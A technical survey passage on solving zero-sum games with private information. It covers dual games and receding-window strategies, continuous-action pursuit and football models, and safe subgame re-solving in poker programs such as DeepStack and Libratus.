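1. Solve the first n stages as a game of their own. The program returns a security strategy for the window and the starting vector μ = −β.
2. After each stage, update μ and the belief about player 2's own state. Finding the new μ takes another linear program.
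3. At the start of the next window, solve an n-stage dual game from the current vector and belief.

Player 2 cannot solve the primal game again in the second window without knowing the current belief about player 1's state. Player 1 follows the same procedure with the roles reversed, using a vector over player 2's states.

The method is not optimal, since each program ignores everything beyond its horizon. To bound the loss, let stage t have weight δ^(t−1), and let stage payoffs lie between 0 and M. In an N-stage game, the worst-case payoff differs from the value by at most

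M · δ^n · (1 − δ^(N−n))/(1 − δ).

The proof uses only the first window. Player 2's strategy is optimal for those n stages, so player 2 concedes at most v_n over them. Player 2 concedes at most M at each later stage. Since payoffs are nonnegative, v_n is no larger than v_N.

A player who discarded the vector after the first window and then played at random would satisfy the same bound, so the bound doesn't show whether carrying the vector forward helps. It can also be too large to be useful. For 36 stages, windows of three and δ = 0.9, with payoffs as in the jamming game below, the bound on the loss is about 1,090, while the sensors' simulated total is about 750.

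### An exchange over an unbounded set

To turn the dual game into a linear program, Orpa and Li have to exchange a minimum and a maximum. In player 1's program, the minimum is over probabilities q for player 2's state, and the maximum is over player 1's strategy and a list U of what that strategy guarantees against each state ℓ of player 2. The objective is Σ_ℓ q_ℓ · (ν_ℓ + U_ℓ), where ν is player 1's vector.

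The set of possible lists U is not compact, although they call it compact in their proof on the grounds that its constraints are linear. The constraints limit each entry only from above. Player 1 may always claim a smaller guarantee than the strategy provides, so the entries can fall without limit.

The result still holds because the probabilities q form a compact simplex, and Sion's theorem requires only one of the two sets to be compact. The pairs of strategies and lists U form a convex set, and the objective is linear in q and in these pairs, so one application of the theorem exchanges the minimum over q with the maximum over the pairs. Li and Shamma's program for the dual game uses the same exchange, with a list that has no upper limit.

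### Jamming an underwater network

Orpa and Li's test game has four underwater sensors that send data to a receiver over two channels, and a jammer that can disturb one channel at a time. Two sensors are active at any moment. Each is 1 or 5 km from the receiver, and the jammer is 0.5 or 2 km away. Neither side knows the other's distances, which change from stage to stage with probabilities that depend on both sides' actions. The payoff is the total capacity of the channels, which ranges from 1.64 to 154.40.

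Exact solutions were feasible only up to four stages. For four stages with δ = 0.3, the value is 112.90. With windows of two stages, the average payoffs over 500 games were:

| Who used windows | Average payoff | Loss compared with the value | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | 116.27 | 3.4 | 18.1 |
| Sensors | 105.49 | 7.4 | 18.1 |

Both losses are within the bound, but the opponent in these games played its own security strategy. Such a strategy guarantees the value but does not necessarily exploit the other side's mistakes, so the worst-case loss could be larger. Each average also has a standard error of about 2.5, by a rough calculation, because the first-stage payoff varies widely with the distances. The first two stages carry 92% of the weight, and the method plays these optimally as a two-stage game.

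In a second experiment, with 36 stages, Orpa and Li compared windows of two and three stages against an opponent with fixed action probabilities. The sensors did better with the longer windows at all nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9. The jammer did better with them up to 0.4 but worse from 0.5 on. At 0.9, it conceded 708 with three-stage windows and 690 with two-stage windows. The jammer's results at these higher discount factors do not support Orpa and Li's conclusion that longer windows help both players. Payoffs against one fixed opponent are also a poor measure of a strategy meant to be safe against all opponents.

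### Continuous actions

A linear program needs a finite list of actions, but a runner can accelerate in any direction. One remedy is to put a grid over the actions. If each player has U actions at each of K steps, the game tree has U^(2K) paths, so refining the grid quickly makes the tree unmanageably large.

*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that optimal play needs very few actions at each point, and that these actions depend on the situation. In the games it studies, both players steer a position x with known, deterministic dynamics. Only player 1 knows the state k, which is one of I possible types. The games have a value under the conditions Cardaliaguet established for continuous time.

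They cut time into steps of length h. In the primal recursion, player 1 announces an action a at each step and player 2 replies with b:

v(t, x, p) = max over σ of Σ_a P(a) · min over b of [ v(t + h, x′, p_a) + h · Σ_k p_a,k · ℓ_k(x, a, b) ].

Here P(a) is the overall probability of a, p_a is the belief after a, x′ is the next position and ℓ_k is the rate of payoff in state k. In the dual recursion, player 2 announces first and spreads the vector μ over several new vectors μ_b:

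w(t, x, μ) = min over y and the μ_b of Σ_b y(b) · max over a of w(t + h, x′, μ_b + h · ℓ(x, a, b)),

subject to Σ_b y(b) · μ_b = μ. At the end, v is the average final payoff Σ_k p_k · g_k(x), and w is the largest μ_k + g_k(x).

In the two-state example, player 2 would lose by revealing the column in advance. Isaacs's condition rules out such losses, so neither player needs to randomise just to be unpredictable. Player 1 randomises only to control what the action reveals about the state.

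To count the actions, let u(p) be the payoff from this step onwards if player 1 reveals nothing during the step, in which case each player can use a single action. By splitting the belief p, as in a repeated game, player 1 can get cav u(p). With two types, cav u(p) is a weighted average of u at no more than two beliefs, one on either side of p. With three types, it is a weighted average at no more than three beliefs around p. With I types, I beliefs are enough, and each needs only one action.

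Player 2's problem has the same structure, with μ in place of p and a convex function in place of a concave one. Since μ has I free entries, while the I probabilities in p must add up to 1, the same argument gives one more point and at most I + 1 actions. But adding a constant to every entry of μ only adds that constant to w, so I actions are enough for player 2 as well.

The tree therefore shrinks to I^K paths for player 1 and (I + 1)^K for player 2, with the opponent choosing a best reply along each path. With two types and ten steps, there are 1,024 and 59,049 paths, however many actions the players have. Ghimire and colleagues also prove that the strategies work in continuous time. Each time step of length h adds an error of order h², and there are T/h steps, so the total error is of order h.

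### When to reveal the target

Numerical solutions can be compared with the exact solution of a pursuit game that G. Hexner solved in 1979. The game has two possible targets, and only player 1 knows which is real. Player 1 wants to end up closer to the real target than player 2 does, and the payoff penalizes each player's steering effort.

Player 1 can go straight for the target, which player 2 will notice, or head for a point in between. Let d_1(t) and d_2(t) measure how fast each player loses by steering for the average target instead of the real one. If the targets are at −1 and 1 and both players steer for the average, player 1 gains

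4p(1 − p) · (d_2(t) − d_1(t))

per unit of time, compared with a game where both know the target. When d_2 is larger, this is concave in p, and when d_1 is larger, it is convex. These are the two extremes from repeated games, where player 1 should hide everything or reveal everything. The formula for the critical time in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* agrees: player 1 should hide the target until the total of d_2 − d_1 is as large as it will ever be, and then go straight for it.

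Ghimire and colleagues' solver works backwards from the end of the game. At each step it samples positions and beliefs, solves a small minimax problem for each, and trains a neural network to predict the value everywhere else. The network's predictions then serve as the future payoffs for the step before. In the ten-step game, the solver found the right kind of deception, but player 1 hid the target until 0.60 ± 0.06 seconds on average over 50 runs, slightly later than the exact time of 0.5 seconds.

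Much of the cost comes from taking small time steps. Ghimire and colleagues reduced it with multigrid, a method for solving differential equations in which a cheap calculation with long steps corrects the broad errors of a calculation with short ones. On one H100 graphics processor, the runtimes were:

| Steps | Without multigrid | With multigrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 10 | 27.6 hours | 10.9 hours |
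| 16 | 46.2 hours | 17.8 hours |

### Comparisons with other solvers

Ghimire and colleagues first compared solvers on a one-step version of Hexner's game. One was CFR+, a regret-based method known from poker. The solvers that needed a grid used between 16 and 144 actions, and their runtimes rose with grid size. The new solver's runtime did not change because it uses no grid.

On a four-step version, the new solver came closer to the exact actions than two other methods, in less time on the same type of processor:

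| Method | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New solver | Continuous | 17 hours |
| JPSPG, which estimates gradients from random perturbations | Continuous | 24 hours |
| Deep CFR, a neural-network version of CFR | 9 | 29 hours |
| Deep CFR | 16 | 34 hours |

Part of the difference in accuracy comes from the test's design. A method limited to 9 or 16 actions cannot choose the exact action if that action lies between grid points, however long the method runs. JPSPG does not have this limitation, so its result is better evidence that knowing the number of actions helps.

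The same idea works with reinforcement learning, where the program learns from simulated play. Ghimire and colleagues had a neural network output I candidate actions and the probability of each in every state, and trained it with two standard algorithms, PPO and MMD. The network came close to the exact solution of the one-step game. Both algorithms failed with a grid of 100 actions. Ghimire and colleagues suspect such algorithms have trouble with solutions that give most actions probability zero. A third algorithm, R-NaD, did better on the grid with little tuning, which contradicts an earlier comparison of these algorithms on other games. The ranking may therefore depend on the game and the settings.

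### A football play

To find a strategy for only one starting position, the solver can skip the value networks and write out every path of the reduced tree. If the dynamics are known, it can then adjust all the actions and probabilities together by following the gradient of the payoff. This method solved the ten-step version of Hexner's game for player 1 in five minutes on a laptop, compared with many hours for a solution that covers all positions.

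Ghimire and colleagues used this method for a play in American football with 11 players on each side. Each player chooses a two-dimensional acceleration at each of ten steps. When opponents meet, the model gradually blends their velocities and weakens their ability to accelerate, which gives a smooth version of a tackle. The offence has two possible plans: either the running back pushes straight up the field, or the quarterback throws and the payoff depends on the attacker who gets furthest.

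If each of a team's 22 acceleration components could take ten values, the team would have 10²² joint actions per step, and the full tree would have 10⁴⁴⁰ paths. The reduced problem took 30 minutes to solve on a laptop. In the solution, the offence hides its plan for half a second before the two versions of the play diverge.

Ghimire and colleagues call this time comparable to the roughly one second that coaching analyses give for a play to become clear. Agreement within a factor of two is weak support, especially since the modelled time depends on the speeds and payoffs they chose. The better check is exploitability, the amount a team could gain by switching to its best reply, which they estimated to be small. But finding the best reply is a hard optimisation problem, and any reply the computer finds gives only a lower bound on the possible gain. The football result is therefore less certain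 than the one for Hexner's game, where the exact answer is known.

### A runner who must not be caught

*State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* treats a one-on-one version of the football problem. The runner (player 1) again tries to get closer to a secret target than the defender, but now incurs an infinite penalty if the defender comes within 0.05 units of the runner, on a field 2 units wide. The paper proves that the game still has a value. Its solver first finds the positions from which the defender can force a catch, then computes values only for the other positions, so the neural networks do not have to fit an infinite jump.

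Without the catching rule, the exact solution is for the runner to head for the midpoint until 0.4 seconds. With the rule, that path can lead straight into the defender, so the runner keeps away from the defender while moving towards the target, and may choose between routes at random. Across different starting positions, the runner hid its choice of target longest when the two targets were about equally far away.

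The solver replaces the set of beliefs with a grid and takes the hull over the grid points. This adds an error of at most twice the grid spacing times the steepness of the value. With a spacing of 0.01, the error is small unless the value changes very quickly with the belief.

The defender's strategy was less accurate, which the paper attributes to an extra dimension in the dual value. The solver stored this value as a function of both entries of μ, while the belief about two types is a single number. In principle, the solver could avoid the extra dimension by storing w only as a function of μ_1 − μ_2 and adding the constant afterwards.

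### Re-solving ten times a second

In *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026) solve games with linear motion and quadratic payoffs much faster. Speed matters because a robot cannot wait 30 minutes for a new plan when the wind pushes it off course.

The method separates what player 1 reveals from how player 1 moves. Once the signal probabilities are fixed at every point of the tree, the beliefs are fixed too, and the remaining game has no private information. The Riccati recursion, a standard formula from control theory, solves this game exactly from the last step to the first. The computer therefore searches only over the signal probabilities, using the gradient of the resulting payoff. On Hexner's game with ten steps, this took under a minute instead of five minutes and gave the correct critical time of about 0.5 seconds.

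Re-solving from the middle of a game took 72 milliseconds on average over 1,600 runs, which the paper rounds to about ten solutions a second. The standard deviation was 60 milliseconds, so some solutions took longer than the 100-millisecond time step.

The runs simulated a drone that can land in either of two zones while an adversary with randomly disturbed velocity attacks it. The best moment to reveal the target depends on the players' positions, so a plan made at the start can become outdated. Re-solving at every step lowered the drone's cost by 0.105 on average (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123). The difference varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.37), so re-solving did not help every time.

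The method works only for player 1. In the dual game, the final payoff is the maximum of several quadratic functions, one for each type. This maximum is not quadratic, so the Riccati recursion does not apply directly. The paper leaves a fast solver for player 2 to future work.

### Types, steps and noise

The reduced tree is small only if there are few types. Ten steps with five types give about 10 million paths for player 1 and 60 million for player 2. Games like Hexner's are easier because paths stop branching once player 1 has revealed the state, as there is then nothing left to split.

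The solver that covers all positions also accumulates errors from the last step back to the start, because each neural network learns from the predictions of the network for the following step. Ghimire and colleagues prove that, with K steps, on the order of K³ · C^(2K) operations are enough to reach a fixed accuracy at the start, where C is at least 1. This bound grows exponentially with K if C is larger than 1. The measured runtimes grew much more slowly, from 2.3 hours per step with 4 steps to 2.9 hours per step with 16, but those runs did not hold the final error fixed. Multigrid reduces the computation but does not remove the exponential term from the bound.

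The bound on the number of actions also relies on deterministic motion. If chance affects the motion or what the players observe, player 1 can no longer steer the belief exactly to the chosen points. According to Ghimire and colleagues, the two recursions then give only lower bounds on the loss of the player who uses them. In our convention, player 1 may therefore get less than the value computed by the primal recursion, and player 2 may concede more in the dual game than the value computed by the dual recursion. A safe strategy would need an upper bound on the loss, and finding a tight one that keeps the number of actions small is still an open problem.

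## Poker programs that re-solve part of a game

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players with no limit on the size of a bet, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for a linear program. Programs that play it compute a rough strategy, called the blueprint, for the whole game in advance, and then recompute the strategy for the rest of a hand while playing it. Here the program is player 2, and the state k is the opponent's private cards.

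### Why the program cannot fix a belief

A poker program has to allow for every hand the opponent might hold, whereas a chess program can ignore how a position arose. The obvious approach, called unsafe solving, is to work out probabilities for these hands from the blueprint and then find the best reply to them.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the danger with sequential matching pennies. Player 1 secretly places a coin with Heads or Tails up, and player 2 then guesses which. Player 2 wins one unit for correctly guessing Heads, two for correctly guessing Tails, and nothing for a wrong guess. In equilibrium both players choose Heads with probability 2/3, and player 2 wins 2/3 of a unit on average.

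Suppose player 2 knows this equilibrium and recomputes the guess after player 1 has placed the coin. Player 2 believes the coin shows Heads with probability 2/3, so guessing Heads wins 2/3 · 1 = 2/3 on average, and guessing Tails wins 1/3 · 2 = 2/3. Every reply is therefore optimal against this belief, and a solver may well return "always guess Heads". Player 1 can then place Tails every time and lose nothing.

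### Counterfactual values

The program therefore has to consider each of the opponent's possible hands separately. The counterfactual value of hand k is the opponent's expected payoff from this point on with that hand, assuming the opponent played to reach this point. It accounts for the deal and the program's own earlier moves, but not for how likely the opponent was to play this way with hand k. If the opponent also plays as well as possible from here on, the counterfactual value is β_k(τ), the state-by-state guarantee for the rest of the game.

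In matching pennies, if player 2 always guesses Heads, player 1's counterfactual values are −1 for Heads and 0 for Tails. If player 2 guesses Heads with probability 2/3, both values are −2/3. The two pairs of values have the same average under the belief, but only the second strategy protects player 2 if player 1 changes strategy.

### The re-solving game and the max-margin game

Coin Toss, a game from *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017), is small enough that one can compare the methods by hand. A fair coin lands Heads or Tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play. Selling gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2 for Heads and −1/2 for Tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 either guesses the side or forfeits. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong or if player 2 forfeits.

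Player 2 should guess Heads with probability 1/4 and Tails with probability 3/4. Playing is then worth the same to player 1 as selling, whichever side the coin lands on, and player 1 gets 0 on average. But suppose player 2's blueprint guesses Heads with probability 1/2, guesses Tails with probability 1/4 and forfeits otherwise. Playing is then worth 0 to player 1 with Heads and 1/2 with Tails. Player 2 stores these counterfactual values, s = (0, 1/2), and looks for a better reply.

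Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, introduced the re-solving game for this purpose. Chance deals the opponent a hand k, and the opponent either stops and takes the stored value s_k or continues into the rest of the game. Let π_k be the probability of hand k given the deal and the program's own moves, leaving out the opponent's. The program then minimises

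Σ_k π_k · max(s_k, β_k(τ)).

The minimum is Σ_k π_k · s_k, and any strategy that raises none of the counterfactual values achieves it. In Coin Toss, player 2 can achieve it by never forfeiting and guessing Heads with any probability from 1/2 to 3/4. The blueprint is also a solution, so a solver may return it unchanged, including its forfeits.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes the max-margin game, in which the opponent chooses the hand and the rules subtract that hand's stored value from the payoff. The margin of hand k is s_k − β_k(τ), the amount by which the new strategy lowers the hand's value. The opponent picks the hand with the smallest margin, so the program maximizes the smallest margin. In Coin Toss, the program guesses Heads with probability 5/8, which lowers both values by 1/4.

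| Player 2's reply | Probability of guessing Heads | Value of playing with Heads | Value of playing with Tails | Most player 1 can get in the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, forfeit 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best reply to the belief | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Re-solving game, without forfeits | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0 to −1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Max-margin game | 5/8 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
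| Optimal | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

(The belief in the second row comes from a blueprint for player 1 that plays with probability 3/4 after Heads and 1/2 after Tails, which makes Heads more likely.)

### The max-margin game is a dual game

Written out, the value of the max-margin game is

min over τ of max over k of [β_k(τ) − s_k].

This is the formula for the dual value w(μ) with μ = −s. The max-margin game is therefore the dual game for the rest of the hand, in which the opponent picks the state and that state's stored value is subtracted from the opponent's payoff. The program's own cards are also hidden, but chance still deals them, as in the dual game with private information on both sides.

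The identity for w now tells us when the max-margin game can improve on the blueprint. Let v(p) be the value of the rest of the game when the opponent's hand has distribution p. Then

w(−s) = max over p of [v(p) − p·s].

The opponent gets p·s against the old strategy at belief p, so v(p) is at most p·s. Therefore w(−s), the maximum of v(p) − p·s over all beliefs p, is at most 0. It equals 0 exactly when the old strategy is already optimal for some belief, and then no new strategy can lower every counterfactual value at once. In Coin Toss, v(p) = −|1 − 2p|, where p is the probability of Heads, and w(−s) is −1/4, with the maximum at p = 1/2.

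*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an extreme case in rock-paper-scissors with a hidden first move. Suppose the blueprint always replies with rock. This is the best reply to scissors, so w(−s) = 0. Playing rock less often would raise the counterfactual value of scissors, so always playing rock is the only solution of both auxiliary games, even though paper always beats it.

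The re-solving game differs from a dual game because chance deals the hand. If we subtract the constant Σ_k π_k · s_k, its payoff becomes

Σ_k π_k · max(0, β_k(τ) − s_k) = max over q of Σ_k q_k · (β_k(τ) − s_k),

where each q_k lies between 0 and π_k. The opponent can leave out a hand by stopping, but cannot give it more weight than chance did. In the max-margin game, q can be any probability distribution, so the opponent can put all the weight on one hand. The re-solving game only prevents increases, while the max-margin game also rewards decreases. Every solution of the max-margin game therefore solves the re-solving game as well.

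### The safety theorem

Burch and colleagues prove that the combined strategy is no more exploitable than the old one if the new strategy raises none of the opponent's counterfactual values at the start of the recomputed part. Exploitability here is measured relative to the value of the game.

The proof works backwards from that point. The program's strategy elsewhere is unchanged, so the opponent's values there are unchanged. At each earlier decision, the opponent takes the largest of the values that follow. At each earlier move by chance or by the program, the value is an average of the values that follow, with fixed weights. If none of the later values has risen, neither the maximum nor the average can rise. Repeating this step back to the start of the game shows that the opponent's best total has not risen.

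Both auxiliary games satisfy the condition. The program can always replay the old strategy, which concedes exactly s_k for each hand, so an optimal strategy cannot do worse in either game. (Hands with π_k = 0 cannot occur whatever the opponent does, so they don't matter.)

The theorem requires exact stored values and exact solutions. If the blueprint is only an approximate equilibrium and the opponent could gain up to ε_S with any one hand, the exploitability can rise by as much as

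(m − 1) · ε_S + ε_R,

where m is the number of hands the opponent could hold and ε_R is the error in solving the re-solving game. Hold'em has 1,326 two-card hands before any public cards appear, so even a small ε_S makes this bound weak.

The theorem also compares the new strategy only with the blueprint. In Coin Toss neither auxiliary game gives the optimal strategy, because the stored values leave out player 1's option to sell the coin. With Heads, playing was worth 0 against the blueprint and selling was worth 1/2. Brown and Sandholm call the difference a gift and add it to the stored value. The limits are then 1/2 for both sides, and the re-solving game allows player 2 to guess Heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, including the optimal 1/4. (A later passage of their paper swaps the optimal probabilities of Heads and Tails.) With the new limits, the max-margin game has player 2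 guess Heads with probability 1/2, which reduces player 1's best average from 3/8 to 1/4. If several later parts of a game could use the same gift, the program has to divide it among them, or they may together concede more than the opponent gave away.

### Measuring exploitability

Burch and colleagues tested the theorem on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They took an almost perfect strategy, deleted its second round and recomputed it. The strategy's exploitability fell towards zero as the solver ran longer when they used the re-solving game, but levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand when they used a fixed belief.

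Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on a shortened form of hold'em. Their blueprints sorted hands into groups and treated all hands in a group alike, while the recomputed strategies distinguished every hand. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand:

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
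| Fixed belief | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving game | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin game | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Max-margin game with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Re-solving game with gifts and estimated values | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Re-solving with a fixed belief does better than the basic safe methods on the two poorer blueprints, but it makes the best blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A player usually cannot tell in advance which will happen, because exploitability is too hard to compute in the full game.

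The last row replaces the stored values with estimates of what each hand would be worth if both players played well. The result is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the blueprint. But if every estimate is within Δ of the hand's value under the best strategy obtainable by changing only the recomputed parts, solving the max-margin game gives a strategy whose exploitability is within 2Δ of that best strategy's. We found the same factor of two for an approximate vector μ in the dual game.

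Schmid reports a test on the last betting round of full hold'em, with a big blind of 100 chips. The smallest margin averaged 101 chips for the max-margin game, 9 for the re-solving game and −519 for a fixed belief. The comparison favours the max-margin game because that game maximises the smallest margin. The large negative margin for the fixed belief is more informative, because it means that some hands became much more valuable to the opponent.

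### DeepStack and Libratus

Two programs used these methods to beat professionals. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that re-solves the game every time it has to act. Between decisions, the program stores only the probabilities of its own possible hands and a list of counterfactual values for the opponent's possible hands, much as player 2 keeps a belief and a vector in the dual game with two-sided information.

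DeepStack's rules for updating its list also match the dual recursion's rules for updating μ. Nobody wins money until a hand ends, so in the dual recursion the opponent's move leaves μ unchanged, while player 2's own action replaces it with one of several vectors that average to μ. DeepStack keeps its list unchanged when the opponent acts, and after its own action it switches to the values computed for that action.

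DeepStack searches only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the counterfactual values beyond that point. Moravčík and colleagues prove that its exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's error, T is the number of solver iterations, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. But to act within five seconds, the program searches only a few bet sizes, so the theorem no longer applies. In 44,000 hands, DeepStack beat professional players by a statistically significant margin.

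Libratus started from a blueprint strategy and re-solved later parts of each hand in greater detail. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it beat four top specialists over 120,000 hands. It won the January 2017 match by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

These results show that programs built around re-solving can play very well, but the results also depend on other parts of the programs, including DeepStack's network and choice of bet sizes and Libratus's blueprint. Neither match included a version of the program that differed only in its auxiliary game, so we cannot tell how much of the margin came from duality.

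A program can also win against some opponents and still be easy to exploit. When Burch and colleagues used re-solving to improve a coarse Leduc strategy, the fixed-belief method won about 0.004 chips per hand more against the original strategy than the re-solving game did, but its exploitability was 0.39, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the re-solving game. Moravčík and colleagues cite a similar result for hold'em. Four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including top entries from 2016, could each lose more than three big blinds per hand to an opponent designed to exploit them, which is four times what they would lose by folding every hand.

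### Choosing among equally safe strategies

The re-solving game often has many solutions. In Coin Toss they all have the same value in the auxiliary game, but in the whole game player 1 can get anything from 1/4 to 1/2 against them. The best of them concedes 1/4, which is less than the 3/8 that the max-margin solution concedes. Kubíček and colleagues show that, in general, a re-solving solution can beat the max-margin solution, contrary to a common view that the max-margin game is always at least as good.

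A proposed refinement chooses among the solutions by requiring the opponent to pick each option in the auxiliary game with at least a tiny probability, which then shrinks to zero. The program must therefore play sensibly even against hands with which the opponent would rather stop. These probabilities can be based on the opponent's blueprint, so that the beliefs it implies affect which solution is chosen but cannot override the safety limits.

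Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement on Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice and a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, with 25 partly trained blueprints and 20 random ones for each game. It reduced exploitability by more than 50% in some cases. In the re-solving game, using the blueprint's probabilities worked about as well as using a fixed belief, without the risk of doing worse than the blueprint. It also did better than the max-margin game in Leduc hold'em.

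The choice of probabilities matters. In Coin Toss, the refinement stops player 2 from forfeiting. But in the blueprint, player 1 plays too often with Heads, so the refinement makes player 2 guess Heads as often as the safety limits allow, with probability 3/4. Player 1 can still get 1/2, the same as against player 2's blueprint.

### Reinforcement learning during play

These solvers need a list of every situation that could have arisen, which is too long in many games. In their paper on test-time reinforcement learning, Kubicek and colleagues instead continue training the blueprint's neural network during play. A second network generates possible hidden situations, and a small temporary network selects whether the opponent stops or continues. They use the re-solving game because that choice always has two options. In the max-margin game, the opponent would choose among all the possible hands,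 and the number of hands may be unknown.

The safety theorem does not apply exactly, because the stored values are the network's estimates and training stops before it reaches an equilibrium. Kubicek and colleagues prove another bound for training that penalises departures from the blueprint. If the blueprint has exploitability ε, the penalty has weight η and payoffs are at most R in size, the new exploitability is at most

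ε + R · √(4ε/η).

For ε = 0.01, R = 1 and η = 0.2 (the weight used in the paper's experiments), this is about 0.46, so the bound is weak unless the blueprint is already extremely good. The bound also assumes that the program retrains on the whole game. If it retrains only on the rest of the game with a fixed belief, its exploitability in the whole game can exceed the bound.

In small games, the extra training clearly improved weak blueprints but made the strongest ones slightly more exploitable in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em. In Battleship, programs that trained during play won more than 80% of games against blueprints that had received the same amount of extra training beforehand. In large games, the fixed-belief version often did better than the re-solving version, but exploitability was too hard to compute, so these results do not show which version is safer.

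### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, limiting what the opponent can gain also limits what the program can lose. With three players, money can also move between the two opponents. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give an example where the program's new move transfers 1 from one opponent to the other. The opponent who loses 1 could avoid the loss by switching actions, so the players' strategies no longer form an equilibrium. The new move still passes the usual check because the most this opponent can get has not changed.

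The re-solving game also weights hands incorrectly when there are several opponents. The value of one opponent's hand depends on how the others played to reach this point. The standard weights π omit this dependence, and no single set of weights is right for every opponent.

Li and Huang measure the gap, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. They prove that re-solving increases the gap by at most the sum of four amounts:

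- what the program could still have gained in this part of the game by improving on its blueprint;
- how much the opponents' best-response values rise, added over all opponents;
- how much the players' total payoff can change, which is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee;
- the program's error in solving this part.

A program can calculate a version of this bound after re-solving and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high. Li and Huang tested this on small poker games, calling an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. When the program switched to the best reply to the blueprint, between 12% and 100% of updates were harmful, depending on the game and the number of players. With the standard re-solving game and three players, 29% were harmful in Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc hold'em. The check rejected every harmful update and accepted 41% of all updates in Kuhn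 poker and 86% in Leduc hold'em. With six players, the check took 27.2 seconds and re-solving took 170 minutes.

The gap describes all the players' strategies together, so an update that raises it does not necessarily hurt the program. In one of Li and Huang's two-player examples, the program collects a payoff that its blueprint missed. Its guaranteed payoff stays the same, but the gap rises from 1 to 2 because the opponent now has more reason to avoid that part of the game. The bound also holds only if the program calculates the opponents' best replies to the end of the game, so it does not cover programs like DeepStack that estimate values beyond a few moves.
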